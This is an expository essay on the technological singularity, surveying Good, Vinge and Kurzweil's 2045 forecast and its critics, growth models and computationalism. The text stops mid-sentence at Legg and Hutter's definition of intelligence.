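# The Technological Singularity and Its Critics: Is General Intelligence a Property of Computers, Societies or Labour?

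## What the singularity and general intelligence mean

The technological singularity is a predicted period in which technology, above all machine intelligence, changes so fast that nobody can foresee life after it. The usual proposed mechanism is an intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines, which design still better ones, and machine intelligence soon far exceeds the human level. For decades the idea was discussed mainly by science fiction writers, futurists and a few philosophers. In 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies began to describe it as under way.

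Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast in July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Elon Musk had been arguing the same since January, and wrote that summer that "We are in the Singularity" because AI is already superhuman at many things. Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, had placed humanity in the "foothills" of it, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred the term "the AI exponential". Axios collected these remarks in August in *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, along with the events behind them. OpenAI was briefing officials in Washington on Astra, a model that, by the company's own account, had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Yet people still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computing infrastructure. AI systems had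 not achieved full recursive self-improvement, in which they repeatedly build more capable successors with little human help.

In July Altman placed humanity inside the singularity. By December, according to Sanders (2026) in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, he placed it "on the eve of the singularity". Sanders adds that the term has no agreed measurable threshold, which may explain the change.

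Others reject the claim outright. An invited researcher answered Altman in Mapping Ignorance's *We are not 'in the singularity' with AI* (2026). The philosopher David Thorstad had gone further before any of these statements, writing in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that "the falsity of the singularity hypothesis should be uncontroversial". Who is right depends a good deal on what "singularity" means, and people have used the word in different senses.

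### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The idea that progress might accelerate without limit is older than the term "technological singularity." Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace it to the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the rate at which coal extraction doubled. Adams later extended the law to thought and expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

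The term "singularity" comes from a secondhand account of a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann. In an obituary of his friend, *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. The passage does not mention intelligent machines. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function is not well-behaved. For example, 1/x has no value at x = 0 and grows without bound as positive x shrinks towards 0. An "essential singularity" is a point near which a function of a complex variable comes arbitrarily close to every value, though it is unclear whether either man had this technical meaning in mind.

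The singularity and general intelligence both appear in the work of the British mathematician Irving John Good. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good inferred an "intelligence explosion". Thorstad traces the best-known form of the singularity hypothesis to this passage. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) expected such machines to design all their successors, but declined to guess what principles they would use.

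Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, applied the word "singularity" to machine intelligence. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* dates his first use of the term in print to a magazine column of January 1983. Ten years later, he gave the idea its classic statement in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four ways it could arise: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He called the event a singularity because it is a point where "our models must be discarded". He thought writers of technically careful science fiction had already run into this difficulty when they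 seriously tried to extrapolate and met "an opaque wall across the future", which was getting nearer.

Vinge remarked that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of normal progress, whereas he himself considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity. He also described what would happen if he were wrong. Hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design work, and some computers would be very powerful but none would ever "wake up".

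The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea, mainly through a 2005 book. He expects human and machine intelligence to merge in the mid-2040s. He bases this prediction on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that evolution and technology progress exponentially because each stage supplies the tools for the next. Fisher and Severini cite a 2013 survey that found nine overlapping theories of the singularity.

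### Three claims under one name

Three claims matter to the argument about AI. Adams and von Neumann claimed that technology accelerates. Vinge claimed that people living before a certain point cannot predict what happens after it. Good claimed that there would be an intelligence explosion, in which machines designing better machines cause machine intelligence to grow rapidly. Writers often treat these as a single claim, and Vinge held all three, but any of them can be true while the others are false.

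The capacity of computer chips doubled about every two years for decades, a pattern known as Moore's law. Most people would call this acceleration, but it was not an intelligence explosion, because a growing number of human engineers produced it. It was also predictable, and Vinge could offer a date because the hardware curve had been "amazingly steady".

Technology could become unpredictable without accelerating progress or an intelligence explosion. If engineers built one machine far cleverer than any person, and it never improved itself or anything else, people might still be unable to foresee what it would do, much as a weak chess player cannot foresee a strong player's moves.

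An intelligence explosion could also leave the wider world changing at its old pace for some time. Companies would have to redesign their work and governments would have to acquire expertise, so rapid change inside the laboratories might take far longer to reach daily life, as Axios observed. Altman's remarks in December suggest that people might still be able to predict the future even if machines improve themselves. He wants governments to limit how far AI may exceed people in intelligence so that, in the words Sanders quotes, "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future". The proposal is not contradictory, though such a limit might not hold.

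Self-improvement does not guarantee an intelligence explosion. Suppose a machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, which designs one 5% better, which designs one 2.5% better, with the gain halving each time. Every machine is better than its maker, but even if the series never ends, the total improvement levels off at about 21%. An explosion requires that the gains not shrink too fast, and this does not follow from machines being able to improve machines.

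Evidence for one of the claims is therefore not automatically evidence for another. Musk's reason, for example, is that AI is superhuman at many things. This is true, but pocket calculators have been superhuman at arithmetic for half a century, and superhuman performance by itself does not show that machines are now improving one another, or how fast.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

To discuss how fast an explosion is, Thorstad first distinguishes relative from absolute growth. A quantity that goes from 1 to 2 and then from 2 to 4 doubles both times, so its relative growth is the same, but it grows by a larger absolute amount the second time. A quantity that grows exponentially doubles in equal intervals of time, so its absolute growth accelerates while its relative growth rate stays constant.

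Exponential growth can also be slow. A quantity growing at 2% a year doubles about every 35 years and takes almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. If it doubles every two years, it takes twenty, because ten doublings multiply it by 1,024. It never becomes infinite at either rate, because an exponential curve has no singularity in the mathematical sense, which is a point where the formula breaks down. Anyone who uses such a curve to date the technological singularity must therefore first choose a level that counts as one.

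Hyperbolic growth becomes infinite at a finite time because its doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. The simplest example is a constant divided by the time remaining until a fixed date. This quantity doubles each time the remaining time halves, and on the date itself the formula divides by zero. Exponential growth follows dN/dt = aN, so each unit contributes the same amount to growth however many units there are. Hyperbolic growth can follow dN/dt = aN², in which each unit contributes more as the total rises. It is the usual model of an intelligence explosion because, if cleverer machines are better at designing machines, the relative growth rate ought to rise with the intelligence already achieved.

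Thorstad describes a model that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2014. Intelligence takes 7.5 months to double and 17.9 months to reach a thousand times its starting level, and the curve goes to infinity at month 18. The first doubling takes over a third of that time, the next nine or so take about ten months, and infinitely many more follow in the last three days.

The date predicted by one hyperbola of this sort has already arrived. In November 1960, Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, published *Doomsday*, a paper in *Science* on human population growth. It began with the usual assumption in population biology, that crowding slows growth. This produces the logistic or S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling, and it fits fruit flies in milk bottles well enough. But people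 communicate, so they can combine until the whole population is in effect playing a single game against nature, and a larger population may then be better at keeping itself alive. In *News just in*, the mathematician Sarah Hart (2026) puts the point more simply, noting that people have an advantage over bacteria because they can think.

If growth per head rises with numbers, the result is a hyperbola. Von Foerster and colleagues fitted one to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, with a typical error of about 7%. The formula that came out was

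N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / τ^0.99

where N is the number of people and τ the number of years left until the date at which N becomes infinite. The best fit put that date at 2026.87, give or take five and a half years, which the authors rendered as Friday, 13 November 2026. At any moment the next doubling would take about half of the time left. (The paper prints 0.445 of it, but its own equations give 0.50.) The formula yields roughly 2.8 billion people for 1960, twice that by 1993, 11 billion by 2010 and 22 billion by the end of 2018.

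*Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) shows that the actual population stayed close to the curve until the 1990s and then diverged from it, although the growth rate had peaked in the 1960s, just as the paper came out. The predicted doomsday passed without incident. A month earlier, the world had about 8.3 billion people, according to *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026), and demographers in many countries had begun to worry about too few births.

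Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, stresses that von Foerster's paper was tongue-in-cheek and that he expected some control on population to intervene. When such a formula reaches infinity at some date, this is best read as a sign that the formula must fail before then. It doesn't show when the formula will fail or how high the quantity will have climbed.

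Thorstad concludes that a period of accelerating growth, however well documented, is poor evidence that the acceleration will continue, so those who predict an explosion must argue separately that it will. This seems right, and the two thousand years of good fit illustrate it vividly. But he also describes the eventual effect on total population as relatively modest, which may understate it. Population grew fivefold, from 1.6 billion in 1900 (his own figure) to 8.3 billion in 2026, and this transformed the planet. Growth can bring a society into unprecedented conditions even if it slows long before approaching infinity.

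### General intelligence and AGI

An intelligence explosion is usually described as growth in general intelligence, the ability to learn and perform well across many kinds of task. A chess program that can only play chess lacks it, however well it plays. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, defines AI broadly as any computational system whose complex behaviour helps it to reach goals. Within AI, he distinguishes the automation of particular tasks, which occupies much of the field, from work on "general AI", which aims to create a generally intelligent agent.

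Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches people across most or all intellectual tasks, but definitions differ in important ways. Fisher and Severini deliberately avoid precision, asking only that a system match or surpass human intelligence across "a range of different tasks". A system might meet that description years before it could do most of what people do. AGI is a weaker notion than Good's ultraintelligent machine, which has to surpass the cleverest person at everything, and reaching AGI would not by itself be a singularity in any of the three senses.

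Most forecasts assume what may be called computer-style intelligence, which is information processing inside one system, measured either by the operations the system performs or by its scores on tasks. Vinge reports that participants at a 1992 workshop compared computers with brains in this way. Some put the largest machines of the day within a factor of a thousand of the brain's raw power, while others thought that ordinary hardware might be short by a factor of ten billion. Despite this spread, both camps assumed that there was a single quantity to estimate.

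Operations are a convenient measure because they have grown so regularly. Doubling every two years for fifty years multiplies a quantity by about 33 million. Thorstad discusses a claim that the intelligence of artificial systems has grown by the same factor in half a century, and he reasonably asks what "intelligence" could mean for this to be both true and important. Task scores are closer to what people care about, but they do not show how a system acquired its skill. The AI researcher François Chollet has therefore proposed defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much experience it needed. By that standard, a system that scores highly after enormous practice may be less intelligent than one that scores slightly lower after very little. Some philosophers doubt that general intelligence is a coherent concept, and Thorstad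 sets that doubt aside only for the sake of argument.

### What divides the positions

Fisher and Severini divide the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AGI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who do not. They argue that the disagreement is fundamentally philosophical rather than technical. This is perhaps half true, because the two sides disagree on three questions, each of which is partly factual and can be informed by evidence.

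An explosion needs many doublings in a row, and the growth may not last that long. Population shows that a feedback that worked for two millennia can weaken within a generation. It is also unclear whether AI can go beyond what people have written, drawn and programmed, which is what today's models learn from. If their abilities only rearrange that material, more computing power may make existing human abilities faster and cheaper to use without producing the superhuman intellect that Vinge thought essential. A third uncertainty is whether one system can hold the abilities of a society. No single person knows how to run a hospital or build a computer chip from raw materials, because such abilities are spread across many people and their tools, habits and institutions. If a computer can take all this in, computer-style intelligence is enough for a singularity. Otherwise, a machine might outscore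 every individual on every test and still depend on the society around it.

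## Kurzweil's case for a singularity in 2045

Ray Kurzweil has argued since the 1990s that computing will grow exponentially for long enough to bring about a singularity. He estimates how much computation a human brain performs, works out when people will be able to afford that much, and then asks when machines will vastly exceed the whole human race. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) outlined the argument. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) set the date at 2045, and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (Kurzweil, 2024) kept it.

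### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil thinks most forecasts of technology are too conservative because people assume progress will continue at its present rate. In the 2001 essay he estimates that the overall rate of progress doubles every ten years. If each decade of this century runs at twice the pace of the one before, the first decade brings 20 years of progress at the year-2000 rate, the second 40, the third 80, and the whole century 20,460. This is presumably how he arrives at "on the order of twenty thousand years of progress".

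The acceleration comes from feedback. Engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's, so every improvement speeds up work on the next. Kurzweil finds the same pattern in biology, where DNA recorded the results of evolution's experiments and made later ones faster. He regards technology as a continuation of biological evolution and expects both to follow the same law.

For computing he turns the feedback into equations. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to power:

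V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V

Together these give dW/dt = c₁c₂W, which is ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil then adds that spending on computers, N, also grows exponentially, so that dW/dt = c₂NV. The growth rate then rises exponentially, and V follows what he calls a double exponential. (The exponent in his printed formula rises only with the square of time, but solving the equations does give a double exponential.) The second equation is the weak point because it assumes that a given amount of computing always yields the same amount of new knowledge. If each advance takes more research than the last, growth will be slower.

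His evidence is a chart of 49 calculating machines from the whole of the twentieth century, showing how many operations per second $1,000 bought. The doubling time was three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and about one year by 2001. The curve he fitted to the chart is

log₁₀(operations per second per $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

In his 2024 book, Kurzweil reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing in 2023 as in 2005, after inflation, and that price-performance doubles about every sixteen months. His 2001 curve gives an increase of about 220,000 times over the same period, with the doubling time falling to eleven months, so growth fell short of it by a factor of about twenty. The comparison is rough, since the two charts may not measure the same kinds of machine in the same way. But sixteen months is also longer than the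 one-year doubling time he reported in 2001. Growth has remained exponential but has not become double exponential, which matters a good deal for the date of the singularity.

### How he arrives at 2045

Kurzweil estimates the human brain's processing speed, which can't be measured directly, by taking a region whose function engineers already understand, working out how much computation would do the same job, and scaling up. His first example, in the 2005 book, comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec. Part of the retina detects edges and motion about ten million times a second. Moravec estimated that a computer needs about 100 instructions for each detection, or a billion instructions per second. The brain weighs some 75,000 times as much as the neurons in that part of the retina, so scaling by weight gives roughly 10¹⁴ operations per second for the whole brain.

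A simulation of how people locate sounds also leads to 10¹⁴, and one of the cerebellum to 10¹⁵. Kurzweil adopted 10¹⁶ to be cautious. He allowed 10¹⁹ for "uploading" a particular person, because copying a personality might require reproducing individual connections between neurons. By 2024 he had returned to about 10¹⁴. In a passage quoted in Live Forever Club's *the singularity is nearer*, a collection of quotations from the book, he recalls defending that figure in 1993 against his mentor, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky.

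The agreement among these estimates is less reassuring than Kurzweil suggests, because they all assume that the rest of the brain computes much as the best-understood parts do, and those parts may be the simplest. Still, his figures fit later work reasonably well. Joseph Carlsmith, who reviewed several methods of estimation for the foundation Open Philanthropy in 2020, thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough to match the brain's performance, provided somebody found the right software. He thought it unlikely that more than 10²¹ would be needed. Kurzweil's estimates for ordinary intelligence are close to Carlsmith's lower number, but Carlsmith's two numbers differ by a factor of a million.

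Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁷ operations per second by the early 2030s, when the world would be spending about a trillion dollars a year on computing. A trillion dollars is a billion times $1,000, so one year's production would supply 10²⁶ operations per second. Ten billion human brains, at 10¹⁶ each, have the same total capacity. Machines would be adding that much capacity every year, but he did not consider this change profound enough to count as the singularity. He calculated that by the mid-2040s $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ operations per second. One year's production would then be 10³⁵, a billion times the capacity of all human brains, so he chose 2045.

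Nothing unusual happens to the curve in 2045, and Kurzweil wrote in 2024 that he uses "singularity" as a metaphor. The same figures would give an earlier year to a reader who considers a thousandfold increase profound, and a later one to a reader who thinks a trillionfold increase is necessary.

He also argues that the date hardly depends on the estimate for the brain. If the true figure is a thousand times higher, he writes, that would delay the singularity by about eight years, and a figure a billion times higher would delay it by only about twenty-one. These delays are short because he assumes that doubling times will keep shrinking. If the doubling time stayed at sixteen months, the delays would be thirteen and forty years.

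The last part of the forecast has the same difficulty, and 2045 looks too early by Kurzweil's own method and later figures. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ operations per $1,000 takes thirty doublings, which he fits into about fifteen years. At sixteen months each, they would take forty years, moving the billionfold threshold to the 2070s even if he is right about the early 2030s. Using his lower estimate for the brain would bring that date forward by about nine years, and a tenfold rise in spending would bring it forward by a little over four. Better software could do more, since a program that needs fewer operations has the same effect as a faster computer, but his calculation does not include it.

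### A merged civilisation

Kurzweil gets the billion in this calculation by comparing all the computing power that the world will produce in a year, whoever owns it and whatever they use it for, with the total for human brains. He does not suppose that it will all belong to one machine. In 2001 he wrote that the new intelligence would still represent our civilisation, which is "already a human-machine civilization". In the 2024 book, people connect the upper layers of the brain's cortex to computers in the cloud during the 2030s, and extend their minds "many millions-fold by 2045". AI would then be an extension of people and not their competitor. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of* says that the singularity in his sense isn't HAL, the computer that turns on its crew in the film *2001*. Critics who object to the idea of one giant mind are therefore not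 quite describing his view.

A total number of operations also doesn't measure how well they are organised. Kurzweil calculates that the atoms in a one-kilogram rock change state in ways that amount to about 10⁴² operations per second, vastly more than all human brains together, but he notes that the rock does no useful work. A billionfold increase in computation is a billionfold increase in intelligence only if people and machines can organise it about as well as a brain does. Kurzweil believes they can, but his calculations of total computation do not establish this.

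### Milestones and S-curves

Progress in general has no unit of measurement comparable to operations per dollar, so Kurzweil supports his wider claim with a chart of historical milestones. The first steps in the evolution of life took billions of years, and the major changes of the Cambrian explosion took tens of millions. Stone tools, fire and the wheel took tens of thousands of years. By the year 1000, a fundamental change in technology took only a century or two, and by 2001, he thought, it took a few years. When he plots the time between milestones against how long ago they occurred, on two logarithmic axes, the points lie close to a straight line.

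The physicist Theodore Modis, whose own list of milestones Kurzweil had used, objected that the choice of events was selective. Such selection could produce the line. For example, a historian who remembers recent events in more detail than distant ones might name milestones 1,600, 800, 400, 200 and 100 years ago. The gaps are 800, 400, 200 and 100 years, which make a straight line on Kurzweil's axes even if the true rate of change never varied. The pattern is also hyperbolic and implies infinitely rapid change on the day the historian draws up the list, so a historian with the same habits in 1900 would have found a singularity in 1900.

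Kurzweil answered by combining fifteen lists from different sources, including encyclopaedias and museums. This protects him from the charge of picking the events himself, but it does not help if all fifteen compilers share the same bias towards the recent past. I think the milestone chart is the weakest part of his case, and he could drop it without changing the calculation for 2045.

Modis also held that real growth follows S-curves. Early data cannot settle whether he is right about any particular technology. Take a quantity that starts at 1 and has a ceiling of 1,000. After n of its initial doubling times, the S-curve gives

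N = 1000 / (1 + 999/2ⁿ)

After five doubling times, N is 31 on the S-curve and 32 on the exponential. Few historical measurements are accurate enough to distinguish the two curves at that point. After ten doubling times the values are 506 and 1,024, and after fifteen they are 970 and 32,768. The curves diverge later if the limit is higher. With a limit of a million, they differ by only about 0.1% after ten doubling times.

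Kurzweil agrees that growth in any individual technology levels off. He calls Moore's law an S-curve, and in 2001 he expected it to end by 2019. But he argues that when one technology nears its limit, another takes over, and the succession as a whole remains exponential. Computing had already passed from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Critics often compare this growth to that of rabbits in Australia, which multiply until they run out of food. Kurzweil answers that the physical limits of computation are extremely remote. A kilogram of matter could in principle perform at least 10⁴² useful operations per second.

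The reply has some force, since four successful changes of technology are evidence and the rabbits could not invent a new food supply. However, a chain of S-curves stays exponential only while engineers keep finding the next technology in time, and the equations do not guarantee that they will. Kurzweil expected the sixth technology to be three-dimensional molecular circuits, probably made of carbon nanotubes, but these have not replaced silicon. Computing still became thousands of times cheaper, so the trend could survive without the successor he named, but his explanation of why it would survive was partly wrong. Growth could also stop far below the physical limit of 10⁴² operations if electricity, money or factories run short.

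### Finding the software

Kurzweil recognised that intelligence requires software as well as hardware. In 2005 he expected the hardware to match a brain to cost about $1,000 by around 2020 and the software to take about a decade longer, which put human-level AI at roughly the end of the 2020s. He correctly predicted that supercomputers would reach 10¹⁶ operations per second early in the 2010s. Japan's K computer did so in 2011, but no machine at the time could hold an ordinary conversation.

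Kurzweil called copying the brain the "most compelling scenario" for getting the software of intelligence. He argued that scanners were improving exponentially and predicted that by 2030 billions of robots the size of blood cells would be able to travel through the brain's capillaries and record every relevant detail. In 2011 Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, objected that the brain gets harder to understand as research proceeds, because each discovery reveals further complexity. He called this effect a "complexity brake". Better scanners would supply more data, but an explanation of how the brain works does not follow from data at any predictable rate.

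Kurzweil had prepared a reply in the 2005 book. Models often become simpler at higher levels. An engineer needs difficult physics to describe one transistor, but only a few formulas to describe a circuit of hundreds of transistors that multiplies two numbers. Likewise, he argued, the design of a brain region is simpler than that of a neuron. The cerebellum, for example, repeats one basic wiring pattern billions of times.

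That dispute remains open as far as the brain is concerned, but AI has advanced without resolving it. Developers built large artificial neural networks, which are only loosely based on biology, and trained them on enormous quantities of text. Allen may well be right that neuroscience slows down as it goes deeper, but this would no longer be a strong objection to human-level AI. Kurzweil deserves some credit for anticipating this approach. His 2001 essay also mentions training neural networks to understand language, after which "our computers read all of the world's literature", though he considered this secondary to scanning the brain and expected it slightly too soon.

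### Progress outside computing

In *Singularity draft review*, the economist John Quiggin (2005) thought that Kurzweil had wrongly generalised from computing to technology as a whole. Quiggin's review copy took six weeks to arrive from America, about as long as a book would have taken to reach his great-grandfather by steamship, while anyone with an internet connection could download many books in minutes. Outside computing, he wrote, technological change had "slowed to a crawl". He noted that Americans spent more time in their cars than a generation earlier, often travelling more slowly, and that nothing from recent biotechnology had affected society as much as penicillin or the contraceptive pill.

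The philosopher Nordmann (2008) also disputed that technology is accelerating at all. Horgan (2025), in *The Singularity Cult*, recalls telling Kurzweil at a 2008 conference that science had made little or no headway against cancer and schizophrenia. This is too harsh about cancer, since cancer death rates in the United States have fallen by about a third since 1991. But that is far slower than the progress of computer chips.

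Kurzweil replies that medicine and manufacturing are becoming information technologies, and that progress in them will then accelerate. In 2024 he pointed out that the cost of sequencing a human genome had fallen by about 99.997 per cent since his 2005 book. But sequencing is the part of medicine that most resembles computing. A doctor who can read a patient's genome for a few hundred dollars may still have no treatment to offer, and a drug trial has to wait for patients to respond. As Quiggin observed, believers in the singularity tend to dismiss such obstacles because they expect future technology to make them irrelevant. For example, slow freight would not matter if people could assemble goods from atoms. This reasoning assumes the acceleration that the argument is meant to prove.

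Quiggin has republished the review twice in the current boom. *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026) appeared in October with a line comparing superhuman AI to fusion power, which is always said to be twenty years away. The comparison looks dated in a year when AI solved long-standing problems in mathematics. He makes a better economic point in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026), published at the end of November, where he asks how strongly demand for computation responds to its price. If the price halves and people buy exactly twice as much, they spend the same as before. Quiggin thinks demand has behaved roughly this way for decades, so information technology has kept a roughly constant share of the economy even as computing power repeatedly doubled. If people buy more than twice as much each time the price halves, computing takes a growing share and may come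 to dominate the economy. If they buy less than twice as much, its share shrinks, however fast computers improve.

He now accepts that AI may radically transform coding and mathematics. He finds it "a bit more plausible" that other fields will remain largely unaffected than that super-intelligent agents will take over the economy, though he says no one can tell for sure. His 2005 criticism describes the following two decades well. It is less useful for judging machines that could do research in the slow fields, because no such machines existed when those fields were slow.

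### His record, and the forecast for 2029

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains long lists of predictions for 2009 and 2019, so readers can compare his confidence with the results. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* criticizes the predictions as awkward to score. For 2009, he predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel and, in the next prediction, that local roads would still be conventional. A scorer who counts these separately gives him one miss and one hit, although the hit was easy to predict.

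Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, asked volunteers to judge 172 of Kurzweil's statements about 2009. He recruited nine of the assessors directly, and they rated 42 per cent of the statements as true or weakly true and 46 per cent as false or weakly false. A separate group was harsher, at 30 and 57 per cent respectively. Kurzweil himself counted 127 of 147 predictions as correct, or 86 per cent. Armstrong considered even 30 per cent much better than chance for predictions this specific, though no one has a good measure of what chance would be here. He called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster "with very poor self-assessment".

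The predictions for 2019 did worse. Thirty-four volunteers judged 105 statements, and about half of their verdicts were outright "false", while only about a quarter were true or weakly true. The assessors unanimously rejected Kurzweil's forecasts that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images projected through eyewear and that a convincing artificial sense of touch would be widely available. They gave high ratings to his prediction that people would use near-unbreakable encryption but still lose their privacy to databases.

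He had also expected most teaching and most meetings to take place remotely by 2019. This came true only for a time in 2020, when the pandemic forced people to use technology they had owned for years. His social forecasts often fail in this way because he tends to assume that people will adopt something once they can. He has done better on software. A reader of Armstrong's results remarked in 2020 that many of the software predictions for 2019, such as speech recognition and live translation, had come true within the previous few years, but that Kurzweil had tended to overestimate changes in hardware and biology.

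Kurzweil's best-known forecast, which he has made since 1999, is that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029. In the test, judges converse by text and try to tell the machine from a person. He has a bet on the forecast with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under rules that Kurzweil describes as much more difficult than the usual ones. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he has also repeatedly made the far stronger claim that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do".

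Expert opinion has moved much closer to Kurzweil's. He cites a 2018 survey in which AI researchers expected human-level machines around 2060. By May 2022, the consensus on the forecasting website Metaculus was exactly 2029. Some forecasters now predict earlier dates than he does. jefftk (2026), in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that an intelligence explosion will start in 2027.

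As of December 2026, the Turing test part of the forecast looks likely to succeed, though the test may come to seem irrelevant. Kurzweil notes that a machine would have to hide some of its abilities to pass, since instant answers to hard mathematical questions would give it away. The stronger claim is still open. Losey (2024) reports in *Ray Kurzweil's New Book* that in 2024 Kurzweil thought AI still lacked sufficient memory for context, common sense about the physical world, and a feel for social nuances such as tone of voice and humour. His 2001 list of human abilities also includes moving through the physical world and responding appropriately to emotion, so success in mathematics and programming would not be enough.

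Kurzweil's 1999 forecast for 2029 has three years left, and the date no longer looks eccentric. If he is right, it will be a remarkable success, but it will not make his calculation for 2045 sound, because that would still need the thirty doublings in fifteen years.

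## The case that intelligence is computation

Kurzweil counts operations per second because he assumes that a machine performing enough of the right operations would be intelligent. This assumption is computationalism, the view that thinking is a kind of computation, which a suitable program could carry out on any adequate hardware. Many AI researchers take this view for granted, but there is an argument for it, starting from a mathematical result about machines.

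### Universal machines

In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing asked what a person can work out by following fixed rules with pencil and paper. He imagined a machine that follows a finite table of rules to read and write symbols on a tape, one square at a time. According to the Church–Turing thesis, machines of this kind can calculate anything that a person can calculate by rote. Nearly everyone accepts the thesis, although nobody can strictly prove it, because "by rote" is an informal idea. Turing did prove that one such machine, called a universal machine, can do the work of any other by reading a description of it from the tape.

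Turing (1950) argued in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that a digital computer can work out what any machine that moves between a finite number of definite states will do. His example was a wheel that clicks through a third of a turn every second unless a lever stops it, and that lights a lamp in one of its three positions. With three positions and two lever settings, a table of six entries describes how the wheel moves, and any digital computer that stores the table can predict its behaviour. The computer then working at Manchester had about 2¹⁶⁵⁰⁰⁰ states, too many to list, but another computer could still imitate it by applying the rules that took it from one state to the next.

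All digital computers can therefore compute the same things, given enough memory and time. Charles Babbage designed his Analytical Engine in the 1830s to run on wheels and cards. With enough storage, it could have done the same calculations as the Manchester machine, though Turing estimated that it would have been about a hundred times slower. He concluded that it doesn't matter in theory that computers and nervous systems both use electricity, and that anyone comparing them should look for "mathematical analogies of function".

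Universality does not show that a computer can imitate the brain. Neurons respond to continuous quantities, and a small error in the size of an impulse can change what happens next. Turing replied that the imitation need not be exact. A differential analyser, a continuous calculating machine of the time, might give π as 3.14 on one occasion and 3.15 on another. A digital computer could not predict which, but it could choose between such answers at random with suitable probabilities, and a reader would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart. Turing had also proved that there are questions no computer can answer. As he observed, nobody has proved that the human mind is free of such limits, although some people take his result to show that the mind surpasses any machine.

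### Functionalism and brain simulation

The philosophical part of the case is functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does. Pain, for example, is whatever state results from injury and leads to wincing, complaint and a wish for it to stop. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor inferred that the same state could occur in different materials, such as human neurons or what Fitz (2025), in *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis*, calls "Martian hydraulics". If a program can reproduce these causal roles, universality implies that any adequate computer can run it. Fitz distinguishes this strong computationalism, on which the mind literally is a computational system, from a weak version, on which scientists must describe thinking in computational terms. Only the strong version implies that a machine running the right program would have a mind.

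Putnam also objected that, given enough freedom in matching physical states to computational ones, someone could interpret the successive states of a rock as the steps of any program. If rocks run every program, saying that brains run some explains nothing. The philosopher David Chalmers answered that a system runs a program only if it would also have responded correctly to other inputs. A calculator that displays 4 for 2 + 2 would have displayed 5 for 2 + 3, but we have no reason to believe anything similar about the rock. This answer seems good enough, though it means that we cannot determine what a system computes by counting its changes of state.

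Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives an argument for AI that does not depend on functionalism. The first step is that the brain is a machine, in the sense of a system of parts that obey laws. The second is that people will become able to emulate it, which means simulating its workings closely enough to reproduce roughly how it behaves. The third is that such an emulation would be an artificial intelligence. Meteorologists simulate storms without supposing that storms compute, and a computer might likewise reproduce what a brain does whether or not the brain is a computer.

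He supports the second step by saying that a simulation can follow microphysical processes as closely as one likes. This shows at most that emulation is possible in principle. No foreseeable computer could track every atom in a brain, so in practice the argument depends on neuroscientists finding a coarser description that keeps everything relevant to behaviour.

Some critics deny that any program can do what the brain does. The physicist Roger Penrose thinks that the brain exploits quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that engineers could then build devices that exploit the same processes. This reply keeps artificial intelligence possible but gives up computationalism, since intelligence would depend on the hardware. A more radical critic might hold that something non-physical steers the brain. Chalmers has some sympathy with dualism about consciousness, but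 he finds little evidence for this form of it.

### Legg and Hutter's definition

An intelligence explosion requires machines that exceed the brain as well as machines that match it, and so there has to be some sense in which one system is more intelligent than another. The AI researchers Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter proposed one. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, began from the informal idea that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned it into a formula:

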